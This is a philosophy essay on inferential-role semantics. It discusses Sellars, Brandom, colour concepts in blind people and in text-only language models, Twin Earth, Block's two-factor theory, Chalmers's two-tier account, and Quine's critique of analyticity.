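An entry move is not an inference, because an inference starts from something that could be true or false, and a traffic light can't be either. O'Shea explains that Sellars put entry moves under rules about how things ought to be, like the rule that parents follow when they train a child to answer "4". English speakers ought to be people who, in normal conditions, respond to red apples by thinking that the apples are red. But this response counts as a thought about red only because of the inferences that connect "red" with other words.

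Inferences can also support a response after it is made. If Ben knows that Ada is good at telling colours and that the light is good, he can infer from her remark that the cup is red. Sellars thought that Ada must herself know she is reliable in order to know that the cup is red. Brandom thinks it is enough if somebody else could vouch for her.

It is a fair question whether a theory that includes entry moves is still inferential. Jaroslav Peregrin, another follower of Sellars, suggests widening the word "inference" to cover steps from situations to sentences. O’Shea objects that this stretches the word beyond recognition, and thinks that Sellars's account works without it. Brandom separates three positions:

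- Weak inferentialism: a word can't express a concept without taking part in inferences, but it may need something else too.
- Strong inferentialism: inferences are enough, as long as we count entry and exit moves as part of the role.
- Hyper-inferentialism: inferences from sentences to other sentences are enough.

Sellars held that inferences between sentences completely determine the "conceptual status" of "red", but that the word's meaning also requires people to apply it to red objects.

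Simonelli argues that strong inferentialism is circular, and that Brandom isn't a strong inferentialist, though most readers take him for one. An entry rule for "red" would be something like "anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to claim that the ball is red". Stating this rule requires the concept of red, which the theory is supposed to explain by the rules for using "red". A referential theorist avoids the problem because she only assigns the property of being red to the word, and doesn't try to say what that property is.

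Michael Kremer recommends solving this problem by accepting weak inferentialism. On his view, people need both inferences and experiences of things as red, and we can't explain either in terms of the other. Simonelli thinks this gives up what made inferentialism worth defending.

How damaging the circle is depends on what the theory is trying to explain. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say what being red consists in. But an inferentialist may only want to explain why people's word "red" means red and not green, and she can surely mention red things to do that, just as someone can mention cats to explain how a word came to mean cat. The rule would be circular even for her if it required Ada to see that the ball is red, since Ada would need the concept of red for that, whereas seeing a red ball takes only good eyesight.

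Simonelli's own solution is to keep only inferences between sentences, but to include inferences about who can see what:

1. The ball is red.
2. The lighting is good.
3. The ball is in front of Ada.
4. So Ada is positioned to see that the ball is red.
5. Ada is a capable perceiver of colours.
6. So Ada sees that the ball is red.

If Ada were completely colour-blind, line 4 could be true but line 5 would be false. Every line is a claim, so the theory never has to connect a claim with a ball. Simonelli believes Brandom meant this all along.

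But these rules work equally well for every colour, and so do the inferences that the parrot can't make. Red things are coloured and not green, and scarlet things are red. If we exchanged "red" and "green" throughout, along with the names of their shades, all these inferences would still be good, so they can't explain how the two words differ in meaning. Simonelli offers the rules only as samples of a fuller theory, but that theory would need something that treats red and green differently. Entry moves do this, and so does the inference from "this is fresh blood" to "this is red", though that inference looks more like a belief about blood than part of what "red" means.

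### Colour without sight

People blind from birth can't make the visual entry moves for "red". John Locke thought no explanation could make such a person understand light and colour. Someone who had learned that marigolds are yellow might call them yellow while thinking the word stood for their texture.

Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has collected much of the evidence against Locke. In "Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults" (2021), Judy Kim, Bedny and two colleagues compared 20 adults blind from birth with 19 sighted adults, as Emma Barratt reports for the British Psychological Society. They asked participants for the usual colours of 54 kinds of object. The blind participants agreed with one another much less than the sighted participants did. Most knew that school buses are yellow, but not all knew the colour of polar bears.

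Blind and sighted participants agreed much more closely when they judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups rated this as likelier for two lemons than for two cars. They also gave high ratings to things like stop signs, whose colour matters to their use. When they judged how likely two people were to do the same thing with an object, both groups instead rated artefacts above natural things, so the blind participants weren't just following a general idea that natural things are all alike. With real objects, though, blind participants' colour ratings for natural things and for things like cars differed somewhat less than sighted participants' did.

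Another task, described in Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), used imaginary objects in a story about an explorer on a remote island. Participants learned the colour of one unfamiliar object and judged whether another of its kind would match. The answers of blind and sighted participants did not differ reliably. Both groups must have worked out their answers, since they could not have memorised the colours of imaginary objects.

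One blind participant thought that polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. The participant was wrong about polar bears but reasoned well about "black". Someone who thought the word stood for a texture, like Locke's imagined speaker, would have no reason to draw this inference.

Blind people also share many of the looser associations of colour words. In a study reported in 2021, Armin Saysani and colleagues asked 12 blind and 20 sighted New Zealanders to place nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Van Paridon and Lupyan reanalysed the answers in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence* and found the two groups remarkably similar. The blind participants agreed less among themselves, scoring 0.35 against the sighted participants' 0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Is Red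 Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

Other studies found bigger differences. The news site Inverse describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups disagreed most about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them. Blind people may therefore rely less on colour words in everyday reasoning, even when they know the relevant facts.

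These results count against Locke, and against any theory that requires every speaker to be able to make the entry moves for "red" herself. They don't show that inferences alone could have given "red" its meaning, because blind people learn the word in a community where most speakers can see, and they can ask a sighted friend what colour a shirt is.

Suppose a man who has never seen colour says that a shirt is red, then takes it back when his friend looks and says that it is green. They seem to be disagreeing, which requires them to mean the same by "red". This is a problem for a dispositional version that includes entry moves, because the two have different dispositions. A normative version like Brandom's can say that one set of rules governs the public word, and that the man's remark is subject to all of them, including those he can't apply by looking. That would explain why he takes the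 remark back. A referential theorist can say more simply that both speakers use the word to stand for the same colour, but she still has to explain how his word came to stand for it.

### Language models trained only on text

The parrot can say "red" in response to red things, but it can't make the inferences the word licenses. A language model trained only on text can produce those inferences without ever having had contact with red things. Unlike a blind person, it also can't touch or hear anything.

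To explain how text could carry information about colour, van Paridon and Lupyan used a word embedding, a fairly simple program that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words around it. After training on American fiction, the program partly predicted where both blind and sighted people placed colour words on the scales. Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from the scales, such as "the fire was red hot", made no real difference to the predictions. Deleting sentences with linking words, such as "ice", which links "blue" and "cold", weakened them substantially. This deletion removed 31 per cent of the text, but it weakened the predictions more than another that removed 80 per cent. So the program had apparently picked up the link between "blue" and "cold" from what each had in common with words like "ice".

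An association of this kind is not an inference. "Red" and "green" often occur together in sentences about apples, traffic lights and Christmas, but calling something red implies that it is not green. A program that recorded only how closely words are associated could not represent that implication.

Large language models can do much more than record such associations. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) compared a text-only version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) with 19 blind and 59 sighted adults. They asked how many colours each of 60 kinds of artefact was likely to have. Being colourful helps half of these artefacts do their job, such as fairy tale books and fruit sweets, but doesn't help or gets in the way for the rest, such as instruction manuals and painkillers.

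Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all assigned more colours to the objects that benefit from being colourful. The table gives the average correlation between individual estimates and those of a comparison group or the model, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 |
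| Sighted people with GPT-4 | 0.50 |
| Blind people with GPT-4 | 0.50 |

Hauptman and colleagues also paired objects of similar shape, such as the fairy tale book and the manual, and measured how much the colours differed within each pair. On this measure, GPT-4's answers agreed with those of blind people (0.60), but not reliably with those of sighted people (0.23). The researchers conclude that people and models learn about colour from language in partly different ways. They leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like a causal understanding of why makers choose the colours they do, or uses a huge amount of text to imitate people who have that understanding.

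The explanations don't settle this. A blind participant explained that colours in a fairy tale book "grab a kid's attention", which refers to purpose, and GPT-4 gave a similar explanation. But GPT-4 began its explanation for the manual with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen a manual. GPT-4 also dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so the differences may not hold for them. However, newer models often learn from images too, which makes them less useful for testing what can be learned from text alone.

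In "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used conceptual-role semantics to defend the view that models' words have meaning. They argue that a model can recover the roles of words from the relations among words in text, without independent access to what the words are about. The argument works best for "and". If anyone disposed to follow the usual rules for "and" means conjunction by it, so does a model with that disposition. For "red", a strong inferentialist would have to add that the model is missing part of the role.

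Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that not even the model's "and" has a meaning. They compare it with an AND gate, an electronic circuit that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The circuit fits the truth table for "and", but its 1s and 0s could equally represent lights that are on or off. Following the rules for "and" therefore expresses conjunction only if the sentences it joins already express something true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model's sentences don't, because meaning depends on intentions and models have none of the right kind.

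Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is "A bat is stuck in the window", which could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. What a speaker says with it depends on which she has in mind. She means the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to use the word, even without a conscious intention. They argue that a model has nothing similar because it learns only to predict tokens, the small units of text it processes. Any beliefs it might have, on their view, are about statistical correlations between tokens. They also argue that a model gives "bat" the same vector, or list of numbers, in both senses, but this is true only at the first stage of processing. Later stages change the vector in response to the surrounding words, so "bat" has different vectors in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket.

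A model trained on prediction may still be able to infer, because working out what follows from the earlier lines of an argument often helps to predict the last one. For example, when a detective story ends by naming the murderer, that name may be no more strongly associated with the preceding words than the other suspects' names are, so word association may not be enough to predict it.

An inferentialist can add that the comparison with the AND gate assumes what is in dispute. On her view, the sentences joined by "and" have content because they have inferential roles of their own, which the gate's inputs lack. In a model, "The ball is red" leads to "The ball is coloured", excludes "The ball is green", and has a great many other connections. If roles like these give sentences their content, the model doesn't need an intention to supply the content first.

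This reply is more useful to dispositional versions than to normative ones. Current models reliably make simple inferences about colour, which is most of what a dispositional version requires. But in Brandom's game of giving reasons, speakers must also take responsibility for their claims. A model can produce a retraction when someone points out a contradiction, but it is unclear whether it had committed itself to anything. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that models only simulate assertion, and that sophisticated behaviour can't by itself show otherwise. On that view, a model is more like the parrot after its extra training than like the blind man, whose friend expects him to take back what he said about his shirt.

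## "Water" and "arthritis": how a role could determine what a word refers to

The blind man who took back his remark about the shirt relied on his friend's sight, and on the shirt itself, to tell whether he was right. Two thought experiments from the 1970s suggest that sighted people depend on others and on their surroundings in much the same way, even with a word like "water". If so, a word's role in one person's thinking may not be enough to determine what the word refers to.

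### Twin Earth

In *Meaning and Reference*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973) imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. A liquid other than H₂O fills its lakes and falls as rain. Putnam shortened this liquid's long chemical formula to XYZ. Nobody can tell the two liquids apart at normal temperatures and pressures.

Suppose that in 1750, when no chemist on either planet knew what the local liquid was made of, Oscar lived on Earth and had a double, Twin Oscar, on Twin Earth, with the same feelings, thoughts and habits. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, just as their descendants' words do today. If someone had filled Oscar's glass with XYZ, Oscar would have wrongly called it water.

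Putnam explains how a man could make a mistake that no one alive could have detected. When someone points to a glass and says "this is water", she means that the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the one in the glass, and it can take chemists a long time to find out which liquids are the same. She also assumes that the glass contains the stuff that people around her usually call "water", so if it turns out to contain gin, she will withdraw her explanation of the word.

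The two Oscars make the same inferences. Each concludes from "this is water" that it will quench his thirst and put out a fire, and each says "water" in response to the same sights and tastes. Their words therefore have the same short-armed role but refer to different things. Critics have pointed out that the Oscars couldn't be exact physical copies, because human bodies are mostly water, but the argument needs only doubles whose mental states are connected in the same way. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers defines twins this way and also requires them to have the same conscious experiences.

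Externalism is the view that what people mean or think depends partly on things outside them. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now". Some dispute remains about how to get from Putnam's point about words to a conclusion about thoughts. In *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, Dierig (2025) rejects one well-known way of doing this but thinks another works.

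### Elms and arthritis

Putnam also said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" referred to elms, because other English speakers could tell the difference and he relied on them. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Someone who wears a gold ring doesn't need to know how to test for gold as long as a jeweller does. Putnam compared some words to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

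In *Individualism and the mental*, Tyler Burge (1979) extended the point from words to thoughts. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, including that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He then tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

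Burge next imagines the same man, with the same physical history, in a community where doctors apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments as well, including the one in his thigh. There, what he says to the doctor is true. Burge concludes that the man has different beliefs in this community, even though nothing inside him is different. He probably has no beliefs about arthritis, because the word "arthritis" means something else there and he has no other word for arthritis.

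The first half of Burge's story raises a separate problem. The patient and his doctor disagree about whether arthritis can occur in the thigh, so they seem to be thinking about the same disease. But the patient doesn't make the standard inference from "it is arthritis" to "it is in a joint". Greenberg (2000) generalises this objection in *Thoughts Without Masters*. Most leading theories tie having a concept to having a disposition, such as being disposed to make certain inferences. Greenberg argues that these theories wrongly imply that people must fully grasp a concept before they can think with it.

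As with the blind man, Brandom can say that the community's rules apply to the patient's remark, including the rule about joints that the patient doesn't know. This answer is less useful for the Oscars, because the only difference between their cases was in the liquid itself, and in 1750 no expert on either planet had a rule that distinguished H₂O from XYZ.

### Block's two factors

Block accepts that the Oscars refer to different things, and concludes that meaning has two parts. One is a role inside the head, which he calls narrow meaning, and the other is a relation to the world, which he calls wide meaning. He explains what each is for by comparing two sentences:

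- I am in danger of being run over.
- Ned Block is in danger of being run over.

When Ned Block says "I am in danger of being run over" or "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", what he says is true in the same circumstances. But believing the second might not save his life, since he could have forgotten who he is and think he is Napoleon. If Ada believes "I am in danger of being run over", she will jump out of the way just as Block would, although her belief is about a different person.

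| Beliefs | Same narrow meaning? | Same wide meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Block's "I am in danger" and Ada's "I am in danger" | yes | no |
| Block's "I am in danger" and Block's "Ned Block is in danger" | no | yes |
| Oscar's "Water puts out fires" and Twin Oscar's "Water puts out fires" | yes | no |

Narrow meaning helps explain what people do. If both Oscars' trousers catch fire beside a swimming pool, both will jump in, and for the same reason. We need wide meaning to work out whether their beliefs are true.

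Block also argues that psychologists need narrow meaning. Suppose that half the passengers on a bus come from Earth and half from Twin Earth, and the two groups don't differ in relevant genes or in anything that has ever affected their senses. If we describe beliefs only by what they refer to, half the passengers believe that water is wet and the others have no beliefs about water. Psychologists would then have to attribute a large mental difference to something that has had no effect on anyone's body, which Block compares to action at a distance. This is not entirely convincing, because people can differ without differing physically. For example, a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby in Australia, and this doesn't require action at a distance.

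The division lets Block answer an objection from Fodor, who mocked the idea that the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" is a procedure for looking up a sentence in a library. If it were, the question would be about a sentence, not Napoleon. Block replies that the procedure belongs only to the narrow part of the meaning, and that the other part connects the question to Napoleon. For "arthritis", he suggests that the patient's word is connected to the disease through people who know more about it, or that meaning has a third, social part.

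### What keeps the two factors together?

If role and reference are separate, it is unclear why they should ever match. In *Holism* (1992), Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what would prevent a sentence from having the inferential role of "4 is a prime number" and the truth conditions of "Water is wet". Josefa Toribio argued in *Twin Pleas* (1997) that a theory for psychologists can't leave this question open. People who reason about water usually find some and drink it, and a theory that treats their reasoning as independent of what it is about can't explain their success.

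Block connects the two factors by arguing that a word's role determines how it refers, though not what it refers to. His example comes from Kripke. Suppose Moses did none of the things the Bible describes, but was a travelling Egyptian fig merchant who spread the stories himself. Most people would conclude that Moses didn't do those things, not that he didn't exist. According to Block, this is a fact about the role of names in our thinking, and it shows that names don't simply refer to whoever fits the usual descriptions. In the same way, the role of "water" determines a function whose value is H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

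Toribio objects that this shows only which theory of reference is correct, not how a thinker's abilities connect her to the things she thinks about. She also doubts that a role could determine such a function, because whether a speaker is justified in saying something depends on their other beliefs, while what their words refer to does not.

Block's answer would rule out the mismatch between prime numbers and water if the role of "water" already restricted the word's reference to some local liquid. But then the role partly determines reference, and the two factors are less separate than they seemed. He also needs to explain how a pattern of inferences could impose that restriction.

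### Harman's long arms

Harman keeps the two parts together. In his version, roles involve "relations to things in the world, including things in the past and future". Oscar's role for "water" includes drinking H₂O and washing in it, so it differs from Twin Oscar's. Because the relation to H₂O is part of the role, nothing further is needed to make the role match the referent.

It is difficult to say which relations count. Block describes a traveller from Earth who lands in a sea of XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water". She is seeing and touching XYZ, so a long-armed role might seem to make her report true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, and says the relevant relation is to the substance she normally refers to with the word. But if she stays on Twin Earth for thirty years, it is hard to say when XYZ becomes the substance she normally refers to.

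Harman explains how "elm" refers by including the word's role in the minds of experts. Block raises the case of someone who knows of Aristotle only from a conversation she overheard and misunderstood. For her to refer to Aristotle, the name's role would apparently have to extend through the speakers, and everyone they learned it from, back to ancient Greece. Causal theories of reference already describe such chains. Block concludes that if we divide Harman's roles at the skin, we get a short-armed role and an ordinary theory of reference, in which case he and Harman disagree only about words.

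This matters because inferentialism is supposed to be an alternative to theories of that kind. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, treat a word's relation to the world and its role in a language as competing explanations of its meaning. A long-armed role includes both, and what the word refers to seems to depend mostly on its relation to the world.

Harman does claim that even colour concepts depend partly on inference, for example because people treat green as a sign that fruit is unripe. An atomist would deny that any such inference is necessary. So long-armed inferentialists can still disagree with Fodor about what it takes to have a concept, but they can no longer say that inference by itself connects words with the world.

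### From a role to a referent

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke required an account of a concept to include a "determination theory", a rule for getting from the concept's role to its referent. For "and", the rule is to choose the truth table on which the standard inferences always preserve truth. A thinker finds these inferences "primitively compelling", meaning that she accepts them, but not on the basis of anything else she accepts. A review of *Truly Understood* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Peacocke's later view, on which truth and reference help to explain what it is to understand something. This view is closer to the referential theory.

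It is tempting to use the same rule for every word and let "cat" refer to whatever makes our inferences about cats preserve truth. Putnam's permutation argument shows why this fails. Suppose, adapting an example from *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, that the world contains only a cat called Nana and a cherry. We can reinterpret every word by swapping the two:

| Word | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
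|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | refers to the cat | refers to the cherry |
| "cat" | applies to the cat | applies to the cherry |
| "cherry" | applies to the cherry | applies to the cat |
| "furry" | applies to the cat | applies to the cherry |

"Nana is a cat" and "No cats are cherries" are true on both interpretations. The inference from "Nana is a cat" to "Nana is furry" preserves truth on both.

The method works for a world of any size. Let π be any way of swapping things around, so that π(x) is the thing that takes the place of x. A name that usually refers to a now refers to π(a), and a word F that usually applies to x now applies to π(x). The sentence "a is F" is true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the old one. With similar changes to words such as "bigger than", every sentence keeps its truth value, so every inference that preserved truth before still does. Putnam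 extended the result to merely possible situations, so we can't exclude the swapped interpretation by requiring inferences to preserve truth in those as well.

PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that Putnam was arguing against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of how we describe it. He didn't believe that "cat" might refer to cherries, but his argument is also a serious problem for anyone who wants inferences alone to determine what every word refers to.

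If some words already have their referents, the swap no longer works. Suppose "furry" can apply only to furry things. On the swapped interpretation, "Nana is a cat" is still true, because "Nana" refers to the cherry and "cat" applies to it. But "Nana is furry" is false, since cherries aren't furry. The inference from "Nana is a cat" to "Nana is furry" then leads from truth to falsehood, so Peacocke's rule excludes the interpretation.

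Adding the sentence "the word 'furry' refers to furry things" to the language would not fix what "furry" refers to, since we could reinterpret that sentence too. Something other than another sentence has to fix it.

### Chalmers's two tiers

Chalmers builds his theory on this point. Basic concepts, such as those of colour, space and number, make up the first tier and get their referents in some other way. He arranges the remaining concepts in an order above these, and Peacocke's rule assigns each one a referent based on the inferences to and from lower concepts.

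He takes the method from a 1955 paper by Carnap, who proposed finding out what someone means by "horse" by presenting her with descriptions, pictures or films of possible cases and asking whether each contains a horse. People can often answer such questions without being able to define the word. Nobody has found a generally accepted definition of "knowledge", for example, though people largely agree about particular cases. Chalmers suggests that a speaker's inferences about whether someone knows something could include these:

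1. If it is not true, she doesn't know it. (conclusive)
2. If she doesn't believe it, she doesn't know it. (conclusive)
3. If it is true and she believes it with justification, she knows it. (defeasible)
4. If her belief rests on a falsehood, she doesn't know it. (conclusive)
5. If she is right by luck, she doesn't know it. (defeasible)

We start with a description of a case that doesn't use the word "know", and go down the list until a conclusive rule settles the matter. If none does, the last defeasible rule that applies decides the case. If no rule applies at all, the case is indeterminate. Suppose that Ada looks at a clock and comes to believe that it is three o'clock:

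| Case | Rules that apply | Does Ada know the time? |
|---|---|---|
| It is actually four | 1 | no |
| It is three, and the clock works | 3 | yes |
| It is three, but the clock stopped twelve hours ago | 3, then 4 | no |
| It is three, and this is the only working clock in a shop full of stopped ones | 3, then 5 | no |

When the clock has stopped, Ada's belief rests on the falsehood that it is working, so rule 4 overrides rule 3. In the shop, her belief doesn't rest on a falsehood, but she could easily have looked at another clock. Suppose instead that she has no clock but has a reliable sense of time, which she has no reason to trust. If her belief is neither justified nor lucky, none of the five rules applies and the case is indeterminate. Philosophers disagree about cases like this.

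Rule 4 is probably too strict. Ted Warfield argued in 2005 that people can gain knowledge from a falsehood. If Ada counts 125 bookings when there are 124, and infers that 200 chairs will be enough, she surely knows they will be. Making the rule defeasible and adding an exception would give the right answer here, but someone will no doubt find another counterexample. Chalmers accepts that a short list will go wrong in hard cases, but thinks it can still come close to what the speaker means.

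These rules cover possible cases as well as actual ones, so they determine which cases count as knowledge in each scenario, meaning a complete way the world might be. Chalmers calls the resulting function from scenarios to referents a primary intension. We choose the function that makes the conclusive inferences preserve truth in every scenario and the defeasible ones in as many as possible.

### "Water" on both planets

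For "water", the description of a scenario can include what the liquids look like, how they behave, what they consist of, where they are and what their history is. Chalmers, in *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, notes that it must not include facts stated with the word "water", since that would make the result trivial. A simplified version of Oscar's rules might be:

1. If a liquid is clear and drinkable, it is water. (defeasible)
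2. If it is a different substance from the clear liquid that I have mostly drunk and washed in, it is not water. (conclusive)

Oscar could have reasoned by these rules in 1750 without knowing any chemistry, because he could have agreed that a liquid was not water if it turned out to be a different substance. The rules pick out H₂O when applied to a description of Earth with Oscar as "I", and XYZ when applied to a description of Twin Earth with Twin Oscar as "I". "Water" has the same role and the same primary intension for both men, but it refers to different liquids because their surroundings differ.

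A glass of gin satisfies the first rule but not the second. The same is true of the sea around the traveller from Earth, which is clear and, we can suppose, drinkable, but is not what she has mostly drunk. Her report is therefore false, as Putnam thought, and we don't need a separate notion of a normal context to explain why. After thirty years on Twin Earth, however, she may have drunk more XYZ than H₂O. The rules would then imply that her report became true after one particular glass, which can't be right, so they would need refining.

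This gives Block the function from surroundings to referents that he wanted, and also explains what connects his two factors. Oscar's inferences and his surroundings jointly determine what he refers to. A word with Oscar's role for "water" can't refer to a prime number, for example, because no prime number is clear or drinkable.

Chalmers has two replies about "arthritis". The first is to limit his theory to people who have mastered a concept, which excludes Burge's patient, and also Putnam in the case of "elm". The second is more useful. It says that people who rely on others are disposed to infer from "I have arthritis" to something like "I have the disease that people here call 'arthritis'". When the patient reasons this way, his word refers in our community to inflammation of the joints, and in the other community to a wider group of ailments. This fits his behaviour, since he accepts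 the doctor's correction at once. But a small child could pick up the word from her grandmother and worry about her grandmother's arthritis without having any thoughts about words. And not everyone can rely on others in this way, because somebody has to use the word on her own authority.

Richard Kimberly Heck asks what language we should use to describe the cases, and what happens if the speaker misjudges them. Chalmers's official answer is that an ideal reasoner could work out all other truths from a complete description in basic terms. No actual speaker could read such a description, so Chalmers prefers short lists of rules like those above.

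### What fixes the basic tier?

The basic concepts can't include "water", because its referent depends on facts about the surroundings that a speaker may not know. Chalmers thinks that Twin Earth cases don't arise for words such as "zero" and "and", unless the speaker is relying on what others mean by them. His candidates for basic concepts also include those of consciousness, colour, space, time and laws of nature, as well as "ought", "I" and "now".

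He divides these into two groups. Concepts such as "red" get their content from perception, when someone sees a certain shade and takes the experience at face value. This resembles an entry move, but it starts from an experience rather than a red object, so we still need to explain what makes the experience one of red. The philosopher Karen Neander answers by appealing to what perceptual systems evolved to detect, but Chalmers doubts that any such account will be complete. He prefers to say that we are directly acquainted with colours and our own experiences, and is prepared to leave this acquaintance unexplained.

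For logical and mathematical concepts, as for "successor", Chalmers considers either direct intellectual awareness or inferential roles of their own. The second option brings back the permutation argument, because we could swap the numbers around and reinterpret "successor" and "plus" to match. This may be less worrying for numbers than for cats, because many philosophers of mathematics think that only a number's place in the series matters, and such a swap leaves the pattern unchanged.

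A referential theorist could fairly say that Chalmers has conceded her main point, since on his view thought first connects to the world through concepts that don't get their referents from inference. Chalmers can reply that this first tier of concepts is small, and that nobody has a good account of how "knowledge" could get its meaning from a direct link to instances of knowledge. On his theory, inference gives most words their referents, provided that something else has already given a few words theirs.

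## Cats and vixens: which inferences belong to the meaning?

Chalmers's short lists of rules for "knowledge" and "water" leave out most of the inferences people make with those words. For example, Oscar concludes from "this is water" that it will put out a fire, but that inference isn't on the list for "water". Anyone who draws up such a list needs a reason for including some inferences and not others.

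Boghossian (1994), in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, uses the word "dentist" to illustrate the problem. From "she is a dentist", most people infer that she makes a living by looking after other people's teeth. They may also infer that she is probably rich. The first inference seems to belong to the meaning of "dentist", while the second seems to reflect a belief about what dentists earn.

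An inferentialist could instead count every inference as part of a word's meaning. But then "dentist" changes its meaning for Ada if she finds out that dentists earn less than she thought. It would also be hard to see how any two people could mean the same thing by a word like "electron", since people's beliefs about electrons differ enormously.

If only some inferences count toward a word's meaning, analyticity is the natural candidate for what separates them from the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified role for "vixen" with two inferences, from "x is a female fox" to "x is a vixen" and from "x is a vixen" to "x is a mammal". Anyone who understands the words seems able to tell that these inferences are good without examining any foxes.

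Many linguists assume something similar. Fodor and Lepore (1998), who reject the idea, say that practically everyone in linguistics, philosophy and cognitive science accepts it. On this view, "kill" means what it does partly because "x killed y" implies "y died", and a child who learns "dog" has to learn that dogs are animals. Entries in the mental dictionary are "bundles of inferences". But the entry for "dog" can't include everything people know about dogs, or the dictionary will turn into an encyclopedia. It presumably includes "is an animal" and leaves out "often chases postmen", and defenders of the view have to justify the difference.

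### Quine's circle

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that nobody had explained what "analytic" means. His main target was not logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married", which stay true however we reinterpret "man" and "married". It was sentences like "No bachelor is married", which turns into that logical truth if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". Frege had explained analyticity in this way, but the explanation works only if we know what makes two expressions synonyms. Quine considered several answers:

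1. Definition: a dictionary defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man". But lexicographers write this because people already use the two expressions with the same meaning, so the definition reports the synonymy and doesn't explain it.
2. Interchangeability: two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never turns a truth into a falsehood. We have to set aside sentences like "'Bachelor' has fewer than ten letters". Even so, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" could pass this test in a simple language, if every creature with one organ also has the other. They still differ in meaning.
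3. Necessity: we can exclude the heart and the kidney by adding "necessarily" to the language. "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true, but "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a kidney" is not. For this to work, however, "necessarily" has to mean "it is analytic that", and "analytic" was the word we wanted to explain.

Quine said that the argument had the form of "a closed curve in space". He allowed that people can create a synonym by introducing an abbreviation. If Ada announces that "schmuncle" will mean "unmarried uncle", her announcement explains why schmuncles are unmarried. But he later argued that introducing a sentence by stipulation gives it no lasting privilege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives an example. Even if Newton had introduced "force equals mass times acceleration" as a definition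 of "force", physicists would still have judged it by how well the whole theory worked.

Carnap's method of asking people about possible cases may not avoid the circle. We could use it to compare a German's answers about "Pferd" with an English speaker's answers about "horse", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the speakers need to know what counts as possible. If anything without a formal contradiction counts, so does a married bachelor. If only what they can imagine counts, people who know little physics will exclude curved space. Carnap could perhaps avoid this problem by describing the cases himself and asking only whether each contains a horse. But the answers would then depend on both what people mean by "horse" and what they believe about horses, and he would still need a way to separate the two.

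### Can we give up anything?

Another suggestion is that analytic statements are the ones that no experience could make us give up. Quine replied that there are no such statements, because experience tests our beliefs in groups. If a thermometer in a pan of boiling water reads 80 degrees, we can conclude that water doesn't always boil at 100 degrees, that the thermometer is faulty or that we misread it. We can keep any belief if we change enough others, and we could also give up any belief, including a law of logic. Quine mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law that every statement is either true or false.

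Quine pictured our beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. "There are brick houses on Elm Street" is near an edge, because we could refute it by walking down the street. The laws of logic are further in, so we hesitate to give them up. A Quinean can likewise say that some sentences seem analytic because the beliefs they express are central.

This explanation doesn't fit the examples well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nothing is likely to make us give up "There have been black dogs", but nobody thinks it is true by virtue of meaning. "A fortnight is two weeks" seems analytic, although very little depends on it.

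Putnam gave a more vivid example of revision in 1962, using the apparently analytic sentence "Cats are animals". Suppose we discover that the things we call cats are, and always were, disguised robots controlled from Mars. Putnam thought that we could then give up the belief that cats are animals, and that we would say cats had turned out to be robots. If he is right, the meaning of "cat" never guaranteed the inference from "it is a cat" to "it is an animal".

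Someone could say instead that there had never been any cats, only robots that looked like them. Putnam's account of "water" supports his own description, that cats turned out to be robots. If "cat" refers to whatever kind of thing people pointed at when they used the word, it refers to the robots.

If foxes turned out to be robots too, we would have to give up the inference from "vixen" to "mammal". But we would keep the inference from "vixen" to "fox", and it is hard to imagine a discovery that would make us say some vixens were not foxes. The example therefore casts much more doubt on some apparently analytic inferences than on others.

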